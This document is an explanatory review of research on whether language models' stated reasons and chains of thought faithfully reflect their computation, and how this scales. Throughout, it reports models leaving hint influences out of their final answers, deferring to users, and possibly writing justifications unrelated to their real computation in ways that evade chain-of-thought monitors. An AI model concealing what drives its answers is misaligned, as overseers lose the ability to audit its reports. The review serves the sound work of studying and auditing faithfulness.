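Around 2020, researchers were fine-tuning models on human-written reasons so that the models would output a label and a reason together. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, asked whether the two outputs were connected inside T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. A typical question was what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The label was "have fun", and the reason was that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time.

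In one test, the researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the question. Labels and reasons both survived moderate noise and broke down at about the same noise level. In another, they found the words that most affected the label, removed them and retrained the model. This worsened its reasons more than removing random words did. Removing the words that most affected the reason also harmed the labels.

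Wiegreffe and colleagues present these tests as minimum requirements for faithfulness, and both are weak. In the noise test, enough noise will ruin anything a network outputs. The word test shows only that the label and the reason depend on the same parts of the question. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 would probably pass the word test, because it surely depends on the digits of 36 and 59, as Claude's answer does.

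They also tried using one network to write the reason and a second to answer from that reason alone, so that the answer had to depend on the text. This worked poorly because people write reasons for readers who know the question. Given only the human-written reason, the second network answered 84.8% of one set of commonsense questions correctly, compared with 90.4% when it also had the question.

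Training on human reasons might still help if it led models to decide for those reasons. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested this on six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its training data contained many shortcuts, such as the word "sleeping", which tended to appear in pairs that contradict each other. The researchers compared models trained on labels alone with models that also learned to write a reason after the label, and tested both on questions where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

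Writing reasons often made models less dependent on shortcuts when there was little training data, but tended to make them more dependent when there was more. The effect varied with the task and the type of model, and larger models in the same family benefited more. A model trained on more data may therefore give a sensible human reason while relying more on a shortcut than a model that gives no reasons. Ross and colleagues measured only the labels, so their results don't show how often the reasons left out a shortcut that had decided the answer. But human reasons rarely mention that the word "sleeping" is common in contradictions, and nothing in the training encouraged the models to mention it.

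### Predicting their own behavior

More recent experiments test whether models have any information about themselves that an outsider lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to a prompt without first producing them. Each model predicted its own behavior better than other models could. Mayne and colleagues found similar evidence, in that a model's own explanations helped observers more than another model's explanations did.

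This advantage may not show that the model knows its own workings, for two reasons. A model could run through the response internally and then report the feature it was asked about, without knowing why it would respond that way. And *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage may come from differences between the models compared. A model that tends to answer "yes" might predict "yes" for every model. It would be right about itself and wrong about a model that tends to answer "no", without special access to either.

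### Reporting preferences that training put there

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report what drives their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i got a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and Macbeth chose the condo with the higher total

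score = Σ ωᵢ · oᵢ

where oᵢ is the condo's normalised value on that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was really using from 5,000 new choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The models could not see their own choices, and they could not use common sense to guess the weights because the weights were random. As a control, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the weights, the same questions. The table shows the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

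| What the researchers tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on preferences that nobody trained in | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

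A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

The control rules out guessing in the first three rows. It doesn't establish that the models introspected, and the researchers say they are agnostic about that. Fine-tuning a model on 50 choices by a Macbeth who dislikes high ceilings could teach it to associate Macbeth with low ceilings in general. The model could then use that association both to make choices and to describe them, so its descriptions would match its choices without either depending on the other. Such descriptions are still useful to an auditor, but they may become inaccurate if later training changes only the choices.

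The last two rows don't use random weights, so the model's reports could match its choices for another reason. When a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, it has to guess what he would like, and that guess can shape both the choice and the report. Some of the improvement from training may also come from learning how to express a weight as a number.

### Noticing a change to the activations

Other researchers change a model's activations while it reads and ask whether it noticed. Lindsey, for example, added a pattern that represents a concept. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that the change itself can bias a model towards saying yes, so a "yes" alone is poor evidence that it noticed. They therefore asked the model which of several sentences it was reading when its activations were changed.

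In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a version with nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. While OLMo 3 32B read one of the sentences, they added a vector four times as long as a typical activation at each word. They compared the model's answer with a linear probe's at several points in pretraining.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
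|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in pretraining, the information was almost perfectly readable, but the model's answer did not reflect it at all. The model learned to report it later, without any post-training. Its ability to do so also depended on where the researchers made the change. The released model found the sentence 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later. The researchers chose the first-layer setting after comparing several, partly because the released model did best there.

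Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels. Evidently, any such network carries forward a trace of a large disturbance. Rubin and colleagues conclude that finding the sentence does not require a general ability to inspect internal computation. They also cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content, and Tang and colleagues, who showed that an accurate report can rest on something correlated with the signal it is supposed to describe rather than on the signal itself.

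So models have some usable information about themselves. But predicting an output, reporting a trained-in preference and locating a large disturbance are all easier than explaining how the model got from a question to an answer, which is what most auditors want. None of these experiments shows that a model could have described the two routes in the addition example.

### Training a model to explain itself

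If ordinary training doesn't connect a model's reports to the computation they describe, a developer can train it on reports that experiments have shown to be accurate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for three kinds of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. For the most relevant kind, they gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: B" and asked whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. They determined the accurate report by removing the hint and checking the model's answer.

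| Which model explains Qwen3-8B | Whole explanation right | F1 for whether the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 |

The untrained model rarely predicted that its answer would change (8.6% of cases). The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so a model that always predicted "unchanged" should have been right about half the time. The untrained model's score of 8.9% therefore looks too low. Many of its replies were probably in the wrong form, which makes the F1 scores the fairer comparison.

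The trained model's lead over Llama is large, but Qwen3-8B could achieve it simply by working out internally how it would answer the question without the hint. The same internal rehearsal could explain Binder's results.

A second task points to similar activations as another source of the advantage. The trained models described what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B's descriptions of those features at 70.3. But two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1, so a model didn't need to be explaining itself to have the advantage.

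Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the most important word in a text they had classified. To find it, they hid each word w of the text x in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its label ŷ fell:

influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Researchers trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to name the word that most influenced their label. An explanation passed if hiding the named word changed the model's label. On the sentiment of tweets, the share of explanations that passed rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger. Training the models on correct sentiment labels instead barely changed this share.

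The 30% pass rate is low partly because often no single word can change the label. For the smaller model, the training explanations themselves passed only 34.2% of the time, so it came close to what the method could teach. The skill also carried over between styles of explanation, as a model trained to list the word that supported its label got better at rewriting a sentence to reverse the label. On news articles, however, the smaller model's pass rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%. A model would also pass more often if its labels had simply become easier to change, so the test needs a comparison that hides a random word instead.

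### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

A model can learn to recognise an influence without mentioning it in its explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* studies the two skills separately. The researchers inserted a random word or a biased hint into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning to state, yes or no, whether the insertion had changed their answer. They trained others by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for mentioning the insertion in an explanation if and only if it had changed the answer.

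Their score is a correlation between influence and mention. If a is the number of influential insertions that the explanation mentions, b the influential ones it omits, c the harmless ones it mentions and d the harmless ones it omits, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A model that mentions everything scores no better than one that mentions nothing. In tests with random words, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for detecting an influence from about zero to 0.537. Yet when asked to explain their decisions, fine-tuned models often answered that the word had not affected them. Reinforcement learning raised the disclosure score to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B.

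The results for biased hints need checking because the paper reports the same scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both methods, although it used the methods to train and score different skills. The scores are unlikely to match to three decimal places for both models by coincidence, so one pair may be a copying error. The improvement from training on random-word insertions also carried over poorly to biased hints, on which Llama scored 0.178. Training on biased hints and testing on random words did not show the same effect.

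Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to much larger models and to the reasoning text itself:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
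3. If the prediction is wrong, the tested model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator succeed.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The cycle then starts again with the updated model.

The main score is the geometric mean of the share of real influences that the simulator catches and the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears, so admitting to influences that weren't there lowers the score. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the share of real influences caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt helped much less. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two.

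In one example, a user says they ate their husband's last donut and think this was fine. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed. After training, it still agreed, but it wrote that the act was inconsiderate, that it would normally say so, and that it would adjust its answer to the user's view. The model may have learned to report deference that was already there, or it may have learned a new process of reaching one answer and then switching to the user's. Either would make the explanation more accurate.

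Training helped mainly with cues that favor an option, where it raised the score from 34% to 72%. On cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, even though these cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often (18% of the time, compared with 22%). On ordinary variations of a question, the simulator's accuracy improved by about two points, and on two of four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning text. Neither training on cues nor training on ordinary variations helped with the other. A developer who trains a model to disclose the influence of a professor's opinion should therefore not expect it to disclose the influence of a patient's race.

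### The moving target

Training a model on explanations of its decisions can change the decisions. Suppose a developer records 1,000 decisions, half of which a hint changed, and trains the model to mention the hint in exactly those 500 cases. The model learns this perfectly. But training has also shifted its answers, so that the hint no longer matters in 100 of the 500 cases and now matters in 100 of the others. Against the old record, φ is 1. Against the model's current behavior, it is

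(400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / 500² = 0.6

The model now explains its predecessor better than it explains itself. The score can also rise if the decisions move towards the old record while the explanations stay the same.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* acknowledges this problem. The researchers computed the influence labels once, from the original model, and did not measure how much training changed the model's behavior. The paper also contradicts itself about which decisions it used to test the explanations. One passage describes comparing them with the trained model's current decisions, but the list of limitations says that both training and evaluation used the original model's decisions. If the list is right, the reported scores don't show how well the trained models explain their current decisions.

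Researchers have dealt with the problem in different ways. Li and colleagues keep the model being explained fixed and train a copy to explain it. The labels stay correct, but a user who wants explanations needs both models, and the copy is not explaining its own behavior. Doi and colleagues build their training explanations from the original model but test each trained model on its own predictions, so outdated labels can weaken the training without inflating the score. Hase and Potts record the model's behavior again before each round of training. They also train on the model's existing answers to questions without cues, to keep its decisions from changing. Its behavior can still change within a round, but a second simulator, which saw only the answers, did about as well after cue training as before. This suggests that most of the gain came from the reasoning text.

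The order of training matters for the same reason. If a developer teaches a model to report its preferences and then continues with reinforcement learning on other tasks, its preferences may change while its reports stay the same. This drift would make the reports inaccurate even if they had once passed every test.

### Influences that the final answer leaves out

Sometimes a model has already written down what influenced its answer, but not where the user will see it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined the 10,506 cases from the *Lie to Me* experiment in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. It ran a keyword search on the thinking text and the final answer separately.

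| Where the keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the thinking text contained a keyword, the final answer left it out 63% of the time. The share of cases with keywords only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 38.7% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 62.7% when the hint was presented as leaked or unauthorised information.

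Young suggests that models may learn to omit the hint from the visible answer because it would look suspicious there. As in *Lie to Me*, the difference in length could explain the gap just as well. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "previously", could appear in any long discussion. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, but in the donut example from Hase and Potts, that model's final answer was a single letter. If its answers to Young's questions were similar, they were too short to give any reason. The count also includes cases where the model would have chosen the same wrong option without the hint.

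Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the final answer will miss many influences that appear in the thinking text. An auditor with access to both should compare them before concluding that a model cannot report an influence.

### Checking a self-report against behavior

1. **Turn the report into predictions.** "I refused the loan because of the applicant's debts" implies that lower debts would often change the decision and that a different religion would not. The auditor should write down both kinds of prediction before running any tests. Some reports make no testable prediction. Carrying the 1 and Claude's real method both give 95, so only an intervention on the activations could tell them apart.

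2. **Ask more than once, in a fresh conversation.** A model that can see its earlier decisions may infer its reasons from them, as an outsider would. Plunkett and colleagues asked ten times in separate conversations and averaged the replies. If the replies disagree with one another, at most some of them can be right.

3. **Record behavior from the same version of the model.** The auditor changes one factor at a time and repeats each question, to see how often the answer changes by chance. After any further training, including training on self-reports, the old record is out of date. Comparing the old and new decisions shows how far the target has moved.

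4. **Have another model guess the reasons.** It should see the same question and answer, and it should be as similar to the tested model as possible. If its guesses match the behavior equally well, the self-report adds nothing to common sense. Cases in which the model behaves oddly are the most informative, because there common sense gives the wrong answer.

5. **Count false admissions as well as omissions.** Suppose a sentence about religion changed 100 decisions and left another 100 unchanged. The model cites religion in 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. A disclosure rate of 30% may sound like partial openness, but φ is only 0.12, so the citations say almost nothing about when religion mattered.

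6. **Test influences that the training did not cover.** For a model trained to disclose hints in favor of an option, this means hints against an option, ordinary changes to the question and factors such as race or income.

7. **Check the thinking text and the final answer separately.** If the thinking text names an influence that the answer omits, the developer may be able to fix this by asking for a fuller answer. If neither names it, the auditor has to rely on the record of behavior.

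## Predicting the effect of scale

Developers usually train small models before large ones, and they would like to use the small ones to predict whether a larger model's explanations will be less faithful. Published answers conflict, mostly because researchers have measured three different things. The first is need, or how much a model's accuracy depends on writing out its reasoning. The second is following, or whether the model's answer changes to match when someone edits that reasoning. The third is disclosure, or whether the written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

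Suppose a developer tests a small and a large model on the same maths questions and gets these results.

| Measurement | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right without written reasoning | 20% | 75% |
| Right with written reasoning | 70% | 95% |
| Answers that match an edited step | 60% | 85% |
| Influential hints that the text names | 40% | 40% |

In this example, need falls with size, following rises, and disclosure stays the same. The large model can solve most of the questions without writing any steps, but when it does write them, it carries them out accurately, so editing a step usually changes the answer. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would report that faithfulness falls with size, while the third row alone would suggest that it rises.

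Accuracy also sets a minimum for how often written reasoning matters. If a model is right on a share a of the questions without written reasoning and on a share b with it, the reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least b − a of them. That minimum is 50% for the small model and 20% for the large one. The large model might still depend on its written reasoning for every question, but the accuracy figures establish this for only 20% of them.

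### What the 2023 result measured

Lanham and colleagues measured how often models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. According to Bentham and colleagues, faithfulness by this measure rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. Lanham and colleagues concluded that a model produces a faithful chain only if it is capable enough at the task but not too capable.

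This measures how much the model needs the chain, since nobody edits the chain. It closely predicted the results of Lanham and colleagues' truncation and mistake tests. But the truncation results also depended heavily on how well the model could do without a chain. For the 175-billion-parameter assistant, accuracy without a chain and the truncation score were correlated at −0.94 across the eight tasks.

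A model that answers most questions correctly with or without a chain of thought is almost bound to get a bad score. If it is right on a share a of questions without a chain and b with one, it must give the same answer both times on at least a + b − 1 of them. On easy school science, the assistant was 96% accurate either way, so at least 92% of its answers had to match, however it used the chain. On algebra problems, it scored 28% without a chain and 43% with one, which is too low for the formula to set a minimum.

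Very small models can also look unfaithful because they keep picking the same answer letter. Bentham and colleagues found this in the Pythia DPO models, which have 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Faithfulness peaked at 1 billion parameters, but the peak became much flatter after they corrected for letter preferences. The FLAN-T5 models showed no particular trend on their own. In Llama 2, the family with the most capable models in the study, faithfulness fell as model size increased, both before and after the correction. The turning point at 13 billion parameters therefore did not hold for every model family.

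The corrected score mostly tracks accuracy (R² = 0.74). These studies are good evidence that larger models more often reach the same answer without writing out their reasoning, but they provide little evidence on whether a larger model's text is a worse description of its computation.

### Do larger models follow their steps more?

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, directly measured how much models follow their chain of thought. In the task, the letters A to D start in four numbered boxes, and the model is given a list of 2 to 24 swaps. It writes the full arrangement after each swap, so every correct intermediate step is known.

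Suppose the boxes start as ABCD. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives BACD, and swapping boxes 2 and 3 then gives BCAD. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a different valid one and let the model continue. If the edit changes BACD to DACB, a model that works from the written arrangement will end with DCAB. A model that instead tracks the swaps from the beginning will still end with BCAD.

Xin tested 25 models on 1,800 problems each. The 25 include eight checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models and apparently a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. In Qwen3, the share of runs that followed the edit rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. It rose from 27% to 98% in Gemma 3 (1 to 12 billion) and from 7% to 73% in Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion).

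The models needed their written steps on all but the shortest problems. Without them, the capable models averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as guessing, which is right 4.2% of the time because there are 24 possible final arrangements. Accuracy without written steps grew with model size only on two-swap problems, from 9% to 58% in the post-trained Qwen3 models.

How often models followed an edit correlated at 0.99 with their accuracy on the unedited steps, which suggests a less interesting explanation for the trend. A model might always use the written arrangement but make mistakes in later swaps. If it gets each swap right 90% of the time, it will carry an edit correctly through five more swaps in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). The outcomes of the edited runs, shown here for the post-trained models, support this explanation.

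| Model | Followed the edit | Returned to the true arrangement | Did neither | Followed, as a share of runs that did one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7% | 3% | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 18% | 3% | 79% | 86% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 27% | 1% | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 72% | 2% | 26% | 97% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 85% | 1% | 14% | 99% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The small models mostly lost track of the arrangement and rarely ignored the edit in favor of the true one. Among runs that followed either the edit or the true arrangement, even the weakest of these models followed the edit 70% of the time, and it may have returned to the true arrangement by chance in some of the others.

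Xin tries to rule this out by counting only problems on which the model's own steps were right before the edit. Among the 12 capable models, larger ones still tended to follow their steps more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But a model that gets the steps before the edit right can still make mistakes after it. The study is strong evidence that, at least on this task, models don't stop following their steps as size increases up to 14 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence that larger models rely on the text more, rather than using it more accurately.

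The effect of more training data remains unknown. Xin included the OLMo 2 checkpoints to measure it, but none of them learned to track the boxes well enough.

### Does this contradict the 2023 result?

Xin's data can produce the pattern that Lanham and colleagues saw. The post-trained Qwen3-14B was almost always right when it wrote its steps, so the share of its answers that stay the same without the steps nearly equals its accuracy without them. That share is 58% on two-swap problems and about 4% on longer ones. By the 2023 measure, the same model looks mostly unfaithful on the shortest problems and almost perfectly faithful on the rest.

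Xin's models also hardly reach the sizes at which Lanham and colleagues saw a decline. Lanham's measure improved up to 13 billion parameters, and Xin's largest model has 14 billion. This difference is minor, since a recent model can do far more than one of the same size from 2023. Neither study shows larger models following their steps less on problems they can't solve unaided, which a real contradiction would require.

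Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), whom Xin cites, report a result that is harder to reconcile. They inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models, and the larger models lost much less accuracy. Xin's explanation is that an arithmetic error usually conflicts with numbers still in the question, so a capable model can redo that one calculation. To undo an edit in the box task, a model would have to redo every swap up to that point, which these models can't do without writing the swaps out.

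If that is right, a model's tendency to follow its steps depends on how much it would have to recompute compared with how much it can compute unaided. As models get larger, they would follow their steps more until they can do the task unaided, and less after that. Xin expects this to happen first on two-swap problems, but the paper doesn't report following separately for each problem length.

### Disclosure depends on more than size

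The experiments above involved no outside influence, so they don't show whether scale affects how often models disclose one. Across his 12 open-weight reasoning models, Young found almost no relation between size and the share of influential hints that the models acknowledged in their reasoning (R² = 0.07, with size on a log scale). He concludes that training method and model family matter more than parameter count.

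The first part of that finding is uncertain. One developer has not disclosed its model's size, and the other 11 models alone give the same correlation of 0.07. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.39 to 0.75.

The result also depends on how size is measured. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and Young counted only the parameters in use. Counting all of them raises R² to 0.55. Accuracy without hints also correlates with disclosure (0.69). In this sample, the bigger and more capable models disclosed more hints, but the largest two come from one developer, and the models also differ in age and training.

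Size alone does not determine how often a model acknowledges the hints that influence it. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% of influential hints and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged 81.0%. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from the same developer as QwQ-32B, acknowledged 68.3%.

A single rate for each model also hides differences between kinds of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints about how the grader worked, but only 24.2% of those that cited a professor. If the two kinds had influenced it equally often, its combined rate would be 60%. If four-fifths of the influential hints had been about the grader, the combined rate would be 82%, even though the model acknowledged each kind just as often as before. A larger model could therefore seem to disclose more just because hints that cite a professor influence it less often. The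 rate also depends on the classifier. Young's other method put this model's overall rate at 98.9%, the highest of the 12.

Other evidence is no clearer. In Hase and Potts's experiments, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before Counterfactual Simulation Training. Xin cites MonitorBench (Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor, though this tendency was weaker when the deciding factor shaped the intermediate steps. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. A larger model that solves the same problem in fewer words could therefore be harder to monitor simply because its chain of thought is shorter.

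### Capability without written reasoning

Of the three quantities, need has the clearest link to scale. To measure it, researchers make a model answer immediately and see how hard a problem it can solve. They often express the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that this capability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each correct next token, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that log-perplexity, the pretraining loss, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning and can be used to forecast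 a model's strength after pretraining.

One plausible reason for the link is that ordinary text often leaves out intermediate steps. To predict "408" after "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication in its activations. Predicting such text better therefore requires more computation that the model doesn't write out.

OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence in one step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. Writing an intermediate result and reading it back gives the model another step. A looped transformer can do more operations without writing anything, because it passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing each token. As a rough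 illustration, a 48-layer network in which each operation takes six layers can do eight operations in sequence, or 16 if it goes through the layers twice.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence in December. Base models with lower perplexity reliably led to fine-tuned models that could do more without a chain, and architecture could add to this. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

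Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) reports that the check covered 25 open-weight models, though it is an AI-written summary and so less reliable for exact figures. On one benchmark, GPT-6 Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend fitted to earlier models. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look closer to the trend than it otherwise would.

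These correlations don't show that perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. This matters little for forecasting as long as future models keep changing in the same ways, but a new architecture would break that pattern.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing their working, as part of the research behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

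*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimates that the model's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model solved nearly every task in the set, and measuring how quickly its success rate falls with task length would require harder tasks. Suppose it solves 80% of the longest tasks, which take people ten minutes. Its success rate would fall to 50% at 40 minutes if each doubling of length halves the odds of success, but at 20 minutes if each doubling cuts the odds to a quarter.

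The same researchers had earlier forecast, using data up to April 2026, that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra was probably well past 7 minutes by September 2026, and it did much better on tasks that require many sequential steps, such as following a chain of lookups. Xin's finding that no model could track four swaps without writing may therefore not hold for models like this one.

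A faster fall in perplexity may also have contributed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Any forecast based on release dates would therefore have predicted far too slow a fall.

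### Why this permits drift but does not show it

Skip-step reasoning requires a model to be able to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure this ability by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning, so the results don't show whether the model uses the ability when it does write.

Two models could both be right 95% of the time on six-minute problems, with or without written reasoning, even if one ignores its text and the other reads each result from the text and uses it in the next step. They would have the same time horizon, and the b − a minimum would be zero for both. Only editing the text would distinguish them. Cox and colleagues' experiments on anachronisms show why this matters in practice. Replacing the reasoning with dots rarely changed the answers, but replacing it with a misleading argument often did.

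Once a model can get an answer either directly from the question or from its written steps, training can push it toward either route. In arithmetic experiments by Wang and colleagues, models switched to the direct route when the question was a more reliable guide to the answer than the written step, and kept using the step when the step was more reliable. To show that a model is drifting away from its written steps, a researcher would have to find that editing those steps changes the answer less often at later checkpoints, on problems where the model's text still looks much the same.

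A model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't necessarily describe its computation accurately, either. It may need the extra computation that more tokens allow, rather than the words themselves. Xin cites work by Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which models did some of their computation over filler tokens, although the model that Lanham and colleagues tested gained nothing from filler dots. Even a model that needs every written step of a calculation can follow a hint that it doesn't mention.

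Undisclosed computation becomes a bigger concern as models grow more capable. A model that can only do tasks that take a human a few minutes without a chain of thought has to write down any long calculation. If it could do 40-minute tasks that way, it could work out an answer by one method and write a justification based on another. OpenAI calls capability without a chain of thought an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects scaling to make models harder to monitor.

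### What a small model can predict

A developer can forecast a large model's need to write out its reasoning fairly well from small models that share its architecture and training recipe. Suppose three small models have log-perplexities of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 and time horizons of one, two and four minutes without writing. The horizon doubles with each fall of 0.05, so a large model at 0.80 should reach 16 minutes. If the fall per doubling could be between 0.04 and 0.06, the forecast ranges from about 13 to 23 minutes. The perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, tokenized the same way.

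Extrapolating from small models works only if they can already do some of the task. In Xin's experiment, accuracy without written reasoning rose with model size on two-swap problems, which gives a trend to extend. On four-swap problems, it stayed at chance from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so the developer can't predict from those results when it will start to rise and can only keep testing. With 300 four-swap problems, a score above about 6.5% would be an early sign that a model has begun to solve them without written reasoning.

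The table summarises how far each forecast goes.

| Quantity | What smaller models can predict | What the developer must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Unaided capability, from perplexity, within one architecture | Unaided capability after any change of architecture, and on tasks where small models score at chance |
| Following | Probably high on tasks that still require writing, if the model carries out steps accurately | Tasks that the new model can do unaided and the small ones couldn't |
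| Disclosure | Very little | Each kind of hint, on the finished model |

New measurements are also needed after post-training. Xin found that post-training changed following by less than 0.03 in Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more, once the model's earlier steps were right. But Xin turned off extended thinking mode and tested only one task. Yu and colleagues' results are a better guide where reinforcement learning targets a task that the model can do without its text, and in those cases the text often stopped mattering.

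It is also harder for outsiders to measure how much a model needs its written reasoning, because public interfaces don't always let them switch reasoning off. According to Barlark's summary, the December check excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions and marked the remaining cases of reasoning as wrong. That could make a model look less capable without writing than it is. The developer can run the test properly and compare the result with the small models' to decide where to begin editing reasoning steps. If unaided accuracy has risen from 5% to 70% on one kind of problem but is still at chance on another, the large model is most likely to have stopped using its text on the first kind.
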